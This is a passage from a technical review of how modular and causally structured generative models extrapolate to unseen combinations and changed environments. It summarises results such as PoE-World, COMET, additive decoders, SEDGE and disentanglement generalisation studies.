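The results on ImageNet were more modest. The researchers trained a classifier with three outputs, one each for shape, texture and background, and averaged them to label ordinary photographs. They tested it on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The shape output labelled these images by shape in 54.8% of cases, compared with 21.4% for a standard classifier. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. A classifier trained on photographs repainted in other styles labelled by shape in 81.4% of cases, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%.

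A second test used nine broad classes and changed the background behind each object:

| Training data | Original images | Background from the same class | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and recombined images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |

The gap, which measures how much the classifier depends on the background, fell by four points. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points when the background fitted the object and rose by 1.2 points when it did not, so most of the apparent gain in robustness came from losing a useful cue. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often backgrounds in the new environment are misleading. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their images are not good enough to improve accuracy on ImageNet itself.

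### How much the designers supplied

The altered MNIST images are the best evidence for the design, since these experiments used no pretrained networks. They are also its easiest case, because the data sets were made by colouring the digit and the background separately, so the blending formula matched the true process almost by construction. The experiments show that a network can learn the contents of three mechanisms from data in which they always vary together, if someone supplies the right structure. An ordinary VAE trained on coloured MNIST did not separate the mechanisms, and changing one of its latent variables altered both colour and shape.

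The formula is only an approximation for photographs. It cannot make the object cast a shadow on its new surroundings or reflect their light. The mask loss also discourages the intermediate values needed to show a background through a wine glass. These details depend on both the object and the scene, like the earlier example of a cow's hooves sinking into sand, so a generator that treats the two as separate will get them wrong. Sauer and Geiger also point out that their structure does not suit pictures with several objects, or medical images without a clear foreground.

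BigGAN contributed even more, supplying the starting weights for all three ImageNet networks and every image used to train them, in place of real photographs. During training, the combined picture changed only slightly while the separate outputs changed a great deal. The networks could already generate ostriches in suitable landscapes, so they mainly had to learn what to leave out. This is also why training took less than 12 hours on one ordinary graphics card, whereas BigGAN had needed up to 48 hours on 512 specialised cores.

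The distinction between object and background came from U2-Net, which had learned it from 10,553 other images. U2-Net produced the masks and defined the loss that removed objects from the scenery. The additional training improved on U2-Net in some respects. For instance, U2-Net sometimes included parts of trees in the mask of an elephant, and the shape network learned to exaggerate the elephant so that the mask would fit better.

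The ablations switched off losses but did not replace the pretrained networks, so they don't show exactly how much each network contributed. The paper does say that powerful pretrained models were key to good results on ImageNet. The causal structure there seems to have been mostly a plan for dividing up what BigGAN and U2-Net had already learned. This is a legitimate way to satisfy the third premise, that the model's parts match the mechanisms, but it only works if a person knows the mechanisms and someone has trained a suitable network for each.

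### World models made of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to world models, representing the rules of a video game as hundreds of short programs. One program might contain the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another the rule that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left by two pixels per step. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the programs from descriptions of a brief demonstration of the game.

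Each program defines a probability distribution over what happens next. If its rule does not apply, it gives all possibilities the same probability. The model multiplies the distributions, with a weight $\theta_i$ for each program:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}.$$

Suppose the player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. A program for the "left" button gives these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while a program for walls gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the wall program has a weight of 2 and the button program a weight of 1, the wall probabilities are squared before the two sets are multiplied, which gives 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the player about an 88% probability of stopping. Programs that give every speed the same probability don't affect the result.

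The researchers learn the weights by maximising the probability of the observed play, then discard programs whose weight is below 0.01. They also add hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the surface below. In Montezuma's Revenge, these constraints hardly changed the accuracy of single predictions but raised the number of successful plans from two to five out of nine attempts, which suggests that small errors in single steps can ruin a long plan.

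The tests used two Atari games. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and in Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. The researchers also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with more skulls and ladders in a new layout. The agent kept the programs it had learned from the original demonstration and played for at most 3,000 steps before the evaluation:

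| Game | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: average difference in points | −12.3 | −13.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: attempts that reached the key | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The agent still lost at Pong, but it did about as well in the altered games as in the originals. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly predicted 76% of the properties of moving objects in the original and 83% in the altered version. The two versions may not be equally difficult, but there is no sign that the new layout made its predictions worse.

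This is extrapolation to new combinations, because the skulls, ladders and balls obeyed the same rules as before. Changing a rule would be a harder test, and the method might fail it because its programs, though small, readable and easy to edit, need not correspond one-to-one to the mechanisms that could change. One program printed in the paper makes the player jump from a platform by setting the vertical speed to −6. Another handles a jump to the right and lists the speeds for several steps, starting with −6, −7, −4, 0 and 2. That list includes the effect of gravity, which has no separate program. If gravity became weaker, a user would have to find and correct every program that involves a jump or a fall.

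### Learning which mechanism applies

*Compete and Compose* (Lei, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) again uses competition between mechanisms. Its world model, COMET, describes a scene as a list of objects, each with a vector $z_i$. A mechanism is a small network that takes two objects and predicts how the second will change the first. For example, one mechanism might learn how a car stops at a red light and be useful in any city.

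In the first phase, the model learns from several environments with different rules. For each object, it tries every mechanism $m$ with every other object $j$ as the possible influence, and the algorithm trains only the mechanism that gives the best prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \min_{m,j}\, d\big(z_i^t + \Delta z_i^t(m,j),\; z_i^{t+1}\big),$$

where $\Delta z_i^t(m,j)$ is the predicted change and $d$ measures the distance from what actually happened. As with the digits, one mechanism may win nearly everything. To reduce this risk, the researchers train all the mechanisms equally at first, and later choose the winner by its accuracy over several consecutive steps.

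In the second phase, COMET adapts to a new environment without changing its mechanisms. It uses a few recorded sequences to find which pair of mechanism and influencing object best predicts each change. A classifier then learns to choose that pair from the current state alone. The new environment can therefore have different rules about when objects attract, repel or stop for one another, as long as COMET has already learned how they do so.

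Lei and colleagues tested COMET on images of coloured particles, simulated traffic and team sports. They report that it learned recognisable mechanisms without labels and adapted with less data than ordinary fine-tuning. COMET needs examples from the new environment, so it does not extrapolate in the strict sense. Its adaptation is closer to the earlier case in which photographs from a new country showed how often cows stand on grass.

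The design also limits which environments COMET can handle. It cannot add a mechanism for a new kind of interaction, a problem the researchers leave to future work. Because it selects one mechanism and one influencing object at each step, a particle pulled by two others at once does not fit the model well, even if both pulls follow a law it has learned.

### Whether such designs can scale

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, July 2026) reviewed PoE-World, COMET and similar systems and called them "proofs-of-concept that are difficult to scale". PoE-World needs a symbolic description of each scene as input. For the Atari games, its developers used a tool that extracts objects from the console's memory, but they had to correct it by hand for each game and so could not run the method on the full set of games. COMET considers only interactions between pairs of objects. Neither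 method discovers for itself which variables describe the world.

All three reviewers also worked on COMET, so they have no obvious reason to understate its success. But they also propose a new framework, which looks more necessary if existing methods fall short. Still, the limitations they list are specific enough to check against the original papers, which largely confirm them.

Some modular networks, such as mixture-of-experts models, are already very large. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and saves computation by sending each input to only a few of them. Posner and colleagues point out that these subnetworks specialise in whatever improves prediction, so they need not correspond to mechanisms that could change separately. Designs that more plausibly match real mechanisms have remained small.

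Posner and colleagues suggest using sparse attention, which limits how many parts of a network can influence one another. It has already produced simpler internal circuits in models with up to seven billion parameters, and they expect it could also help a model select which mechanism applies to which object. This is plausible because both are problems of selection, but simpler circuits could still divide the work in a way that does not match the mechanisms of the world. To detect such a mismatch, they call for tests in which the true variables and mechanisms are known, so that researchers can check what a model has learned as well as what it predicts.

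## Structural assumptions that guarantee extrapolation

Even a generator with a separate part for each mechanism can be wrong about a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Suppose an output depends on two causes, each either off (0) or on (1), and the data contain three of the four cases: 10 for (0,0), 13 for (0,1) and 15 for (1,0). If each cause adds a fixed amount, the first adds 5 and the second adds 3, so the output for (1,1) must be 18. But the true process could also be

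$$x = 10 + 5z_1 + 3z_2 + kz_1z_2.$$

The last term is zero in the three observed cases and adds $k$ to the fourth. Every value of $k$ fits the data perfectly, so the fourth output could be anything.

The independence of mechanisms doesn't help to find $k$, because the mechanism for $x$ can be separate from the others and never change, whatever $k$ is. To predict the fourth output, a user has to assume something about the form of that mechanism. Assuming that the causes "act separately" isn't enough, because they might multiply the output by 1.5 and 1.3 instead of adding 5 and 3, which also fits the three cases but predicts 19.5 for the fourth.

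### When one object hides another

In images, additivity fails whenever one object covers another. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 50 when no ball covers it, 200 when only a red ball does and 120 when only a blue ball does. If the balls' contributions were additive, the pixel would have a brightness of 200 + 120 − 50 = 270 when both cover it. But if the red ball is in front, the brightness is 200, so the interaction $k$ is −70, which cancels the blue ball's contribution.

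Generators that separate objects usually handle interactions between them with masks that determine which object each pixel shows. In Sauer and Geiger's blending formula, for example, the mask multiplies the texture and the background, so the formula isn't additive. But Sauer and Geiger fixed the formula in advance, so the model doesn't have to learn the interaction from data. Interactions are a problem for extrapolation only when the model has to learn them from cases in which they don't appear.

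### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders that add up one image per object:

$$f(z) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B),$$

where $z_B$ is the block of latent variables for one object, such as its horizontal and vertical position. They proved that if the true process and the fitted model both have this form, a perfect fit can determine images that never occurred in training. The latent variables may be statistically dependent, and no one needs to intervene on them or label them.

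The proof first shows that the fitted model separates the objects correctly. Take two objects with one latent variable each, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the functions that turn the learned variables $\hat z$ into the true ones. On the training data, the fitted decoder equals $f_1(v_1(\hat z)) + f_2(v_2(\hat z))$. Because the fitted decoder is additive, changing $\hat z_1$ must not alter the effect of $\hat z_2$, so the mixed second derivative is zero:

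$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[f_i''\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_1}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_2} + f_i'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial \hat z_1\partial \hat z_2}\right] = 0.$$

Here $f_1'$, $f_1''$, $f_2'$ and $f_2''$ are lists with one number per pixel and colour. If no list is a weighted sum of the others, the equation holds only if all their coefficients are zero. The product of the two first derivatives of $v_i$ is then zero, so near any given point, each true variable depends on only one learned variable.

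Lachapelle and colleagues call this condition on the lists "sufficient nonlinearity". A linear decoder fails it because its second derivatives are zero, and any reversible mixture of the latent variables then fits equally well. The theorem also requires smooth, reversible decoders and a connected training range. If the images came in two unconnected groups, the first learned variable might track the red ball in one group and the blue ball in the other.

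Extrapolation follows almost immediately, because each part of the fitted decoder equals the corresponding true part plus a constant, and the constants sum to zero. In the example with numbers, the first part might return 12 or 17 and the second −2 or 1. These sum to the three observed outputs, 10, 13 and 15, and to 18 for the fourth, which is the only possible prediction. More generally, the model is right about every combination of object values in which each object's value appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination did not. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation.

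Unlike the generator in the earlier example of a cow on sand, an additive decoder can match the training images exactly and still accept the missing pairs of values, because its form determines its output for them. The guarantee doesn't extend to a ball higher than any in training, or ensure that every new combination is physically possible. For example, two solid balls cannot occupy the same place, even if the model renders each one accurately.

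In the main test, the images showed two coloured balls that moved only up and down, and no training image had both balls in the upper half. A second data set let the balls move in two directions, but the researchers removed every image in which one ball hid the other. The table shows how closely the learned variables matched the true ones, from 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs:

| Test images | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
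|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement, combinations seen in training | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Vertical movement, both balls in the upper half | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Two directions, independent positions | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Two directions, dependent positions | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors, so their fit would not have shown which one to trust. Only the additive decoder could also generate images with both balls in the upper half. The 16-point difference on unseen combinations, with standard errors of about five points, is convincing but not precise. The images were also close to ideal for the theory because the researchers had excluded occlusion.

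The user chooses how to divide the latent variables into blocks. Smaller blocks separate more properties but rule out more interactions, since variables may interact freely only within a block. Brady and colleagues had earlier studied a stricter class, compositional decoders, in which each pixel depends on only one object at a time. Lachapelle and colleagues show that such decoders are additive if they are smooth enough. An additive decoder can also represent two beams of light falling on the same spot, which a compositional one cannot.

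### New strengths of a familiar intervention

Additive decoders need each value to appear separately in the training data. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* presents a method that extrapolates beyond the observed range of an intervention, but it requires a record of the intervention's strength. A hypothetical greenhouse can illustrate the method's two steps.

A gardener adds an amount of water $A$ to each plot, and a camera photographs the soil. The soil moisture, which nobody measures directly, is $Z = 2A + V$, where $V$ is moisture from rain and other sources. Plant growth $Y$ depends on moisture through an unknown curve, and also on $V$, because rain comes with clouds, which block sunlight. The data cover values of $A$ from 0 to 3, and the gardener wants to know the average growth at $A = 5$.

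The first step is to learn a representation of the photographs whose average changes linearly with $A$. If the network learned $5Z + 1$ instead of $Z$, the average would be $10A + 1$, which is still linear. This is harmless because the growth curve can adjust to the new scale. If the network learned $Z^3$, the average would contain the term $8A^3$, so the linearity constraint rules it out. Under the paper's assumptions, the constraint leaves only affine maps of the true variables, such as $5Z + 1$.

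The second step uses control functions, a standard method for separating an effect from a hidden common cause. Since $A$ is recorded, the user can compute $V = Z - 2A$ and fit growth as one curve in $Z$ plus another in $V$. Without the second curve, the estimated effect of moisture would include the effect of the clouds. To predict growth at $A = 5$, the user takes the values of $V$ from the data, sets $Z = 10 + V$ for each, and averages the predictions.

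The model still requires data on how plants grow at a moisture of 10. If rain often adds 4 units, some plots with $A = 3$ have already reached that level, so an unseen amount of water leads to a moisture level that is already in the data. If $V$ hardly varied, the data would contain no such plots, and the growth curve at 10 would be a guess. The method therefore extrapolates to unseen interventions by relying on overlap in the hidden variable.

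Synthetic experiments supported the theory, but two assumptions might not hold in a real greenhouse. One is that the gardener does not choose $A$ in response to something that also affects $V$ or growth. The other is that the soil does not saturate. If water starts to run off above $A = 3$, the relation is no longer linear, and the data would not show this.

### Adding up changes in hidden variables

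Additivity is more plausible for some hidden variables than for the data they produce. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) study perturbations, such as combinations of treatments, that shift the average of a hidden state. In the version that *Concept Modulation Models* analyses, the state $c$ is Gaussian with a fixed spread and mean $W(a - a_0)$, where $a$ lists the strengths of the perturbations, $a_0$ is the reference condition and $W$ is an unknown matrix. An unknown one-to-one function turns $c$ into the data.

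Suppose one drug shifts the hidden state $c$ of a cell by 1, another shifts it by 2, and the instrument measures $2^c$. The median measurement is 1 without drugs, 2 with the first drug and 4 with the second. Adding the two increases in the measurement, 1 and 3, to the baseline of 1 would predict 5 for both drugs together. But the drugs' effects add only in the hidden state, where they total 3, so the median is $2^3 = 8$.

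To use this rule, a model has to find the right scale for the hidden state. A comparison of conditions makes this possible. If a perturbation shifts a standard Gaussian by $m$, the difference between the two log densities is

$$\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0) = mc - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2,$$

a straight line in $c$. A second model that fits every condition must also have straight lines, so its hidden scale cannot be a curved version of the true one. With several hidden variables, the observed perturbations must shift the state in every direction. The data then determine $W$ up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden space, which does not affect predictions. The model can predict any perturbation whose difference from the reference is a weighted sum of those observed.

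*Concept Modulation Models* turns this comparison into a general test. It calls the difference between log densities the attribute potential, $\Delta_a(c)$. When two models agree on all observed conditions, there is a map $\tau$ that translates the hidden states of one into those of the other, again under certain assumptions. They also agree on an unseen condition exactly when the same translation works there:

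$$\Delta'_a(c) = \Delta_a(\tau(c)).$$

On its own, this condition mostly restates the problem. A model that can assign any hidden distribution to a new condition can match all the old ones and still be wrong about the new one. This condition becomes useful when some assumption ties the new potential to the old ones. For example, if potentials add up like the outputs at the start of this section, the potential for (1,1) follows from those for (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0).

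### Where independence is enough

In one case, the independence of mechanisms itself supplies the missing assumption. If environments change different mechanisms, *Concept Modulation Models* shows that their potentials add up, whatever form the mechanisms have. Consider the weather stations again. One environment has a warmer climate, which changes only $p(t|a)$, and another counts snow days differently, which changes only $p(s|t)$. Let $p_0$ be the original distribution and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the two altered ones. With both changes at once, the distribution is

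$$p_{12} = \frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_0}.$$

The factors for unchanged mechanisms cancel. Suppose a combination of altitude, temperature and snow has a probability of 0.10 originally, 0.04 in the warmer climate and 0.15 with the new way of counting. With both changes, its probability is 0.04 × 0.15/0.10 = 0.06. In logarithms, this calculation has the same form as 13 + 15 − 10. It also works when altitude, temperature and snow are observed only through images, because the same translation $\tau$ applies in every environment.

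This result is the most direct support the theory gives to the original argument for extrapolation. It also shows that independence provides little by itself, because each change must first be observed separately. The result does not let us predict an unseen mechanism or combine two changes to the same mechanism.

These theorems assume that the same hidden states are possible in every condition. An intervention that holds the temperature at exactly 7.5 degrees violates this, since it makes every other temperature impossible. The assumption also means that the function from hidden states to images never receives an entirely new state, which was one of the main worries about learned parts. The worry remains in practice because, although a Gaussian state can take any value, a finite data set contains hardly any values ten standard deviations from the mean.

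### Allowing some interactions

Additivity is not the only way to determine an unseen combination. A model can allow interactions between pairs of causes if the data include those pairs. Suppose a third cause adds 2 to the output of 10, the first two causes interact by 4, and the second and third interact by −1. The observed outputs are:

| Causes switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| First, second, third alone | 15, 13, 12 |
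| First and second | 22 |
| First and third | 17 |
| Second and third | 14 |

If there is no extra interaction among all three, the output with everything switched on is

$$22 + 17 + 14 - 15 - 13 - 12 + 10 = 23.$$

*Concept Modulation Models* proves a general version of this rule for the logarithms of hidden distributions, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The user lists which interactions may exist, and the data must include each corresponding combination and all smaller ones within it. Any two such models that agree on those combinations must agree on all others.

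With ten causes and interactions only between pairs, 56 observed combinations determine all 1,024. However, the theorem assumes exact agreement, and small errors can grow. To predict the case with all ten causes switched on, the rule adds the values for all 45 pairs, subtracts eight times each of the ten single values, and adds 36 times the baseline. The absolute values of these weights sum to 45 + 80 + 36 = 161, so if the fitted log densities are off by up to 0.01, the prediction can be off by up to 1.61, or a factor of five in probability. This is a worst case, but it suggests that the theorem is most useful for combinations only slightly larger than those observed.

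### Unseen combinations of descriptions

In *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid assumptions about the form of the functions. Their framework, SEDGE, is for requests such as a picture of a peacock eating ice cream, when the training data contain peacocks and creatures eating ice cream but never both together. A model that computes the picture from the two descriptions was not trained on this pair of inputs. In SEDGE, the features of a picture instead determine whether it fits each description. The model can therefore learn separately which features fit each description, then search for features that fit both.

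The theory assumes that the descriptions are independent once the features are known. If we already know a creature's beak, posture and so on, whether it is eating ice cream doesn't depend on whether it is a peacock. Each description must occur somewhere in the training data, and the combination must be possible in reality. The process that left the combination out of the data can depend only on the descriptions.

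If the two descriptions depend on separate and unrelated features, the model can sample one set of features from pictures that fit the first description and the other set from pictures that fit the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the correct distribution.

Sharing a feature makes the problem harder. Suppose an open beak or mouth matters for both descriptions, and occurs in 20% of peacocks, 90% of creatures eating ice cream and 30% of all creatures. The theory combines these as

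$$p(\text{open} \mid \text{both}) \propto \frac{p(\text{open} \mid \text{peacock})\;p(\text{open} \mid \text{eating})}{p(\text{open})}.$$

This gives 0.2 × 0.9/0.3 = 0.6 for open beaks and 0.8 × 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.11 for closed ones, so about 84% of peacocks eating ice cream should have open beaks. But the formula requires percentages for the whole population, and the data omit the peacocks eating ice cream. Zhang and colleagues prove that the data therefore don't determine the distribution in general. They do determine it approximately if the omitted cases are rare. Without that assumption, the model can still construct at least one valid example, provided some value of the shared feature occurs with each description. This guarantee is much weaker, because a valid picture could still be very untypical.

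They tested the framework on simulated data with three features, one of which affected both descriptions. The score measures the distance between the generated and the true distribution of unseen cases, and is zero when the two are identical. One version of the method improves the features step by step, while the other guides a diffusion model:

| Process behind the data | Step-by-step search | Guided diffusion |
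|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Descriptions cause features, none shared | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Descriptions cause features, some shared | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| One description also affects the other | 0.103 | 0.097 |

The independence of the descriptions seems to matter most. When the researchers removed it from the model instead of the data, the diffusion score rose from 0.047 to 0.069, while removing the preference for few connections between features and descriptions hardly changed it. They also report that results worsen gradually as the omitted cases become more common. The diffusion scores fit this, rising unevenly from 0.043 to 0.067, but the step-by-step search scored best (0.043) under the most severe violation. Perhaps this test did not violate the assumption strongly.

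The evidence from real images is weaker. GPT-4o rated how well pictures matched the text of 75 prompts with new combinations. SEDGE scored 53.0%, compared with 51.9% for SANA, the generator it builds on, and 50.0% for Aligner, which supplied SEDGE's concepts. The lead over SANA equals less than one prompt out of 75. The paper also shows pictures that compare well with those of much larger generators, but the scores don't include those generators. The simulations support the theory under controlled conditions, but the image test doesn't show whether the theory makes a practical difference.

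### What each result requires

All of these results describe when a perfect fit to the data also fixes the answer for certain changes, a stronger claim than the earlier test for $G$-equivalence could make. They differ in what the data must already contain:

| Assumption | What may be new | What the data must contain | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive decoder | The combination of objects' properties | Each value separately, without isolated groups | The correct image for every combination |
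| Interventions act linearly on hidden variables | The strength of the intervention | Recorded strengths and outcomes | The average outcome at new strengths |
| Perturbations shift a hidden Gaussian state | The mixture and strength of perturbations | Labelled perturbations that move the state in every direction | The full distribution for weighted sums of them |
| Changes affect different mechanisms | Several changes at once | The original environment and each change alone | The full distribution with all changes |
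| Only listed interactions exist | Any larger combination | Every combination on the list | The full distribution for all combinations |
| Descriptions share no features | The combination of descriptions | Each description in some combination | The full distribution of features |
| Descriptions share features | The combination of descriptions | Each description, and a shared value found with both | One valid example, or an approximate distribution if omitted cases are rare |

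None of these assumptions allows extrapolation to a completely unfamiliar mechanism. In the weather station example, a model could combine a familiar warming with a familiar change in counting, but it could not predict how a volcanic eruption would affect the climate.

### Which assumptions can data test?

A user can easily check some requirements, such as whether every description occurs in training or whether each change appears by itself. If the hidden variables have been recovered correctly, the user can also test whether the observed perturbations move them in enough directions.

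Additivity can be tested where the data contain all four corners of a square. If the outputs for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are 10, 13 and 15, an output of 18 for (1,1) supports the assumption and 20 refutes it. The training images of the balls allowed this test in the lower half of the picture, but they could not rule out an interaction that appears only when both balls are high. Likewise, the gardener can check that moisture rises linearly up to $A = 3$, but not that it still does so up to 5.

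Other assumptions concern things that the data set leaves out by definition, so the design of the study has to support them where analysis cannot. Counting the training pictures cannot show how many pictures of peacocks eating ice cream are missing. The greenhouse records alone cannot rule out a hidden reason for the gardener's choices, although choosing the amounts of water at random would remove the problem.

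The most useful check is probably to leave out some observed combinations, fit the model to the rest and predict the ones left out. A failure shows that an assumption is wrong or that the fit is too inaccurate to extrapolate. Success is more informative when the omitted combinations resemble the eventual task. Someone who wants to predict the effects of four-drug combinations from data on pairs should measure at least a few combinations of three, because a three-way interaction can't be detected from data on pairs.

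## Tests on unseen combinations and changed environments

Most researchers who have tested these ideas left some combinations out of the training data and then tested the model on them. Models with disentangled latent variables have often done badly, and built-in modules have helped less than one might hope. Most experiments kept every mechanism the same and changed only the inputs, so they test only part of the argument for extrapolation.

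### What a decisive test needs

Suppose a computer program draws faces, with separate instructions for the distance between the eyes, the shape of each eye and the lighting. Researchers train a modular generator and an ordinary one on its pictures. They then change the instruction for the distance, tell both generators about the change, and compare the results with what the program now draws. This experiment would meet four conditions:

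1. The researchers know the true process, so they can produce the right answers.
2. Neither generator has trained on pictures from the altered program, and the researchers have not used such pictures to choose settings.
3. The ordinary generator has a similar size, the same training data and the same amount of tuning, so any advantage of the modular one must come from its structure.
4. The researchers measure whether the new pictures are correct, as well as whether they look realistic.

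The face-stretching experiments and the recombined ImageNet images failed the first condition, because nobody had the correct pictures to compare with.

*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed some kinds of handwritten digit from MNIST, such as thick 7s and narrow 0s, and retrained a VAE with disentangled latent variables on the rest. The model could still reconstruct the missing kinds. This doesn't show that disentanglement helped, because there was no comparison with less disentangled models, which might have done just as well.

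A fair comparison also gives both models the same information. In the particle simulations described earlier, only one network had the formula for charge, so the result reflects the value of both that knowledge and the structure. Equal information is hard to arrange, though. If the distance between the eyes never varied in training, an ordinary generator could receive the new distance as an extra number, but it could not have learned how that number relates to the face.

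### Squares on the wrong side of the picture

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, made the missing comparison. They trained VAEs whose latent variables ranged from heavily mixed to well separated, and asked them to reconstruct images of kinds absent from training. One data set, dSprites, contains simple black-and-white shapes that vary in outline, size, rotation and position. On these images, they ran three tests:

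| What was new | Example left out of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all five factors | Small ellipses in the bottom right corner, within one range of rotations | All models succeeded |
| Every image with a certain pair of values | Squares in the right half | All models failed |
| A range of values | Any shape in the right half | All models failed |

In the first test, the researchers divided each factor's range into three parts, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and left one combination out of the training images. These still included the same ellipses slightly further left or slightly larger, so a model could succeed by imitating similar pictures.

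In the second test, which is the important one, models trained on squares in the left half and other shapes in the right half could not draw squares in the right half. Models with mixed latent variables tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with well-separated variables drew a neat shape of the wrong kind, the one most like a square that they had seen in that half. A second data set, with coloured objects in a room, gave the same pattern of success and failure.

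Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true values of all the factors. Its average score improved, but it still did not draw the missing combination, so perfect latent variables were not enough. A single network turned all five factors into an image, and nothing in its design made it learn a square's outline separately from the square's position. The theorem on additive decoders does not guarantee success in this case, because the outline and position of a single object interact at every pixel.

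To test whether reconstruction is too weak a training task to teach a network to combine factors, the researchers designed a task in which the network received two images and an instruction, such as to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. The network learned well-separated latent variables without extra pressure to do so. Its reconstruction error, measured by negative log-likelihood, still rose from 50 in training to 346 in testing when the training data lacked every image with a certain pair of values, and from 32 to about 19,000 when the data lacked a range of values. When the data lacked only one combination, the test error was 14, below the training error of 37.

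The encoder can fail too. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues later asked whether encoders mapped new combinations to the wrong place in the latent space. In experiments with cubes of unfamiliar colours, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found that encoders sometimes encoded even familiar factors incorrectly, regardless of how disentangled their representations were. The generator always reconstructed the cubes in colours from the training set. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers often identified new combinations of shape and size no more accurately than chance.

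### Factors outside the training range

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested whether the problem was specific to VAEs. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, including disentangled VAEs, ordinary image classifiers and networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each model had to infer the factors behind an image, such as an object's size and position. The training set contained about 30% of the images. The rest had new combinations of factor values, or values between or beyond those in training.

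The score for each factor was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the factor}},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. Compared with a random division of the images, scores fell sharply in all three tests on the most realistic data set, which consists of photographs of objects on a robotic finger. There were exceptions on simpler images. Models coped fairly well with new combinations in a data set of coloured rooms, perhaps because the floor, wall and object were always in nearly the same place.

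When a factor lay beyond the training range, the models mostly predicted a value inside it. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

$$r = \frac{|\text{prediction} - \text{training mean}|}{|\text{true value} - \text{training mean}|}.$$

If the average size in training was 3 and a model predicted 4 for an object of size 6, $r$ would be $1/3$. Most ratios were between 0 and 1. On three of the four data sets, different models also made similar mistakes, and their predictions were negatively correlated with the true values.

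However, when only one factor was outside its range, the models still inferred most of the others about as well as before, although less consistently. For example, a network might underestimate the size of an unusually large heart but get its position right. Schott and colleagues call this behaviour modular. It is useful, but it is a property of the network's outputs and does not show that separate internal parts produce them. In preliminary experiments, it did not correlate with another measure of modularity, which is based on how neurons cluster.

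The study also found a correlation of 0.63 between a model's disentanglement and its score. This seems to contradict Montero's group, but the disentangled models still did worse than networks trained directly on the labels. When the researchers replaced the learned latent variables with perfect ones, scores rose to at least 0.99. This was an easy test, because the remaining network only had to reorder the factors and correct their signs. Drawing a picture from the same perfect factors is much harder, and Montero's decoder could not do it.

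The networks in this study inferred factors from images, whereas the principle of independent mechanisms concerns how factors produce images. The inverse of a modular process need not be modular, so the networks' poor performance does not prove that a generator trained on the same images would extrapolate equally badly.

### Adding a penalty for dependence

Training penalties can also encourage separate mechanisms without separate latent variables. Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023) tested two such penalties in *Causal Triplet*, using pairs of images from a household simulator. Each pair showed an object before and after an action, and the network had to name the action. Some combinations of object and action appeared only in the test.

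Without a penalty, the network was right 96% of the time on familiar pairings and 36% on new ones. It had learned to use the object as a clue. A second classifier could identify the object with 87% accuracy from the part of the network meant to represent only the action.

The first penalty was meant to make the representation of the action independent of such clues, and the second favored changes in only a few features between the two images. They raised accuracy on new pairings to 41% and 47%. Liu and colleagues call the improvements significant, but the reported spreads were between 13 and 18 percentage points, larger than either improvement. On entirely new objects, accuracy rose from 48% to 50% and 54%. The experiment has a properly matched baseline, and the benefit is small and uncertain.

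### Do modular networks specialise?

A network can have separate modules that do not correspond to separate mechanisms. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied this problem with artificial data whose rules they knew exactly. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label $c$ for one of the rules:

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

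One rule might be $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ and another $y = x_1 - 3x_2$. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and each modular network had exactly as many modules as rules. The researchers compared four designs:

| Design | How it combines its modules |
|---|---|
| Single network | No modules |
| Ordinary modular network | Learns when to use each module from the numbers and the label |
| Modular network with a hint | Learns when to use each module from the label alone |
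| Perfectly specialised network | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

The comparison covered about 20,000 trained models, with several architectures and sizes. The perfectly specialised networks usually did best, both on familiar data and when the inputs were more spread out or the sequences longer. The advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, a single network was often as good and sometimes better.

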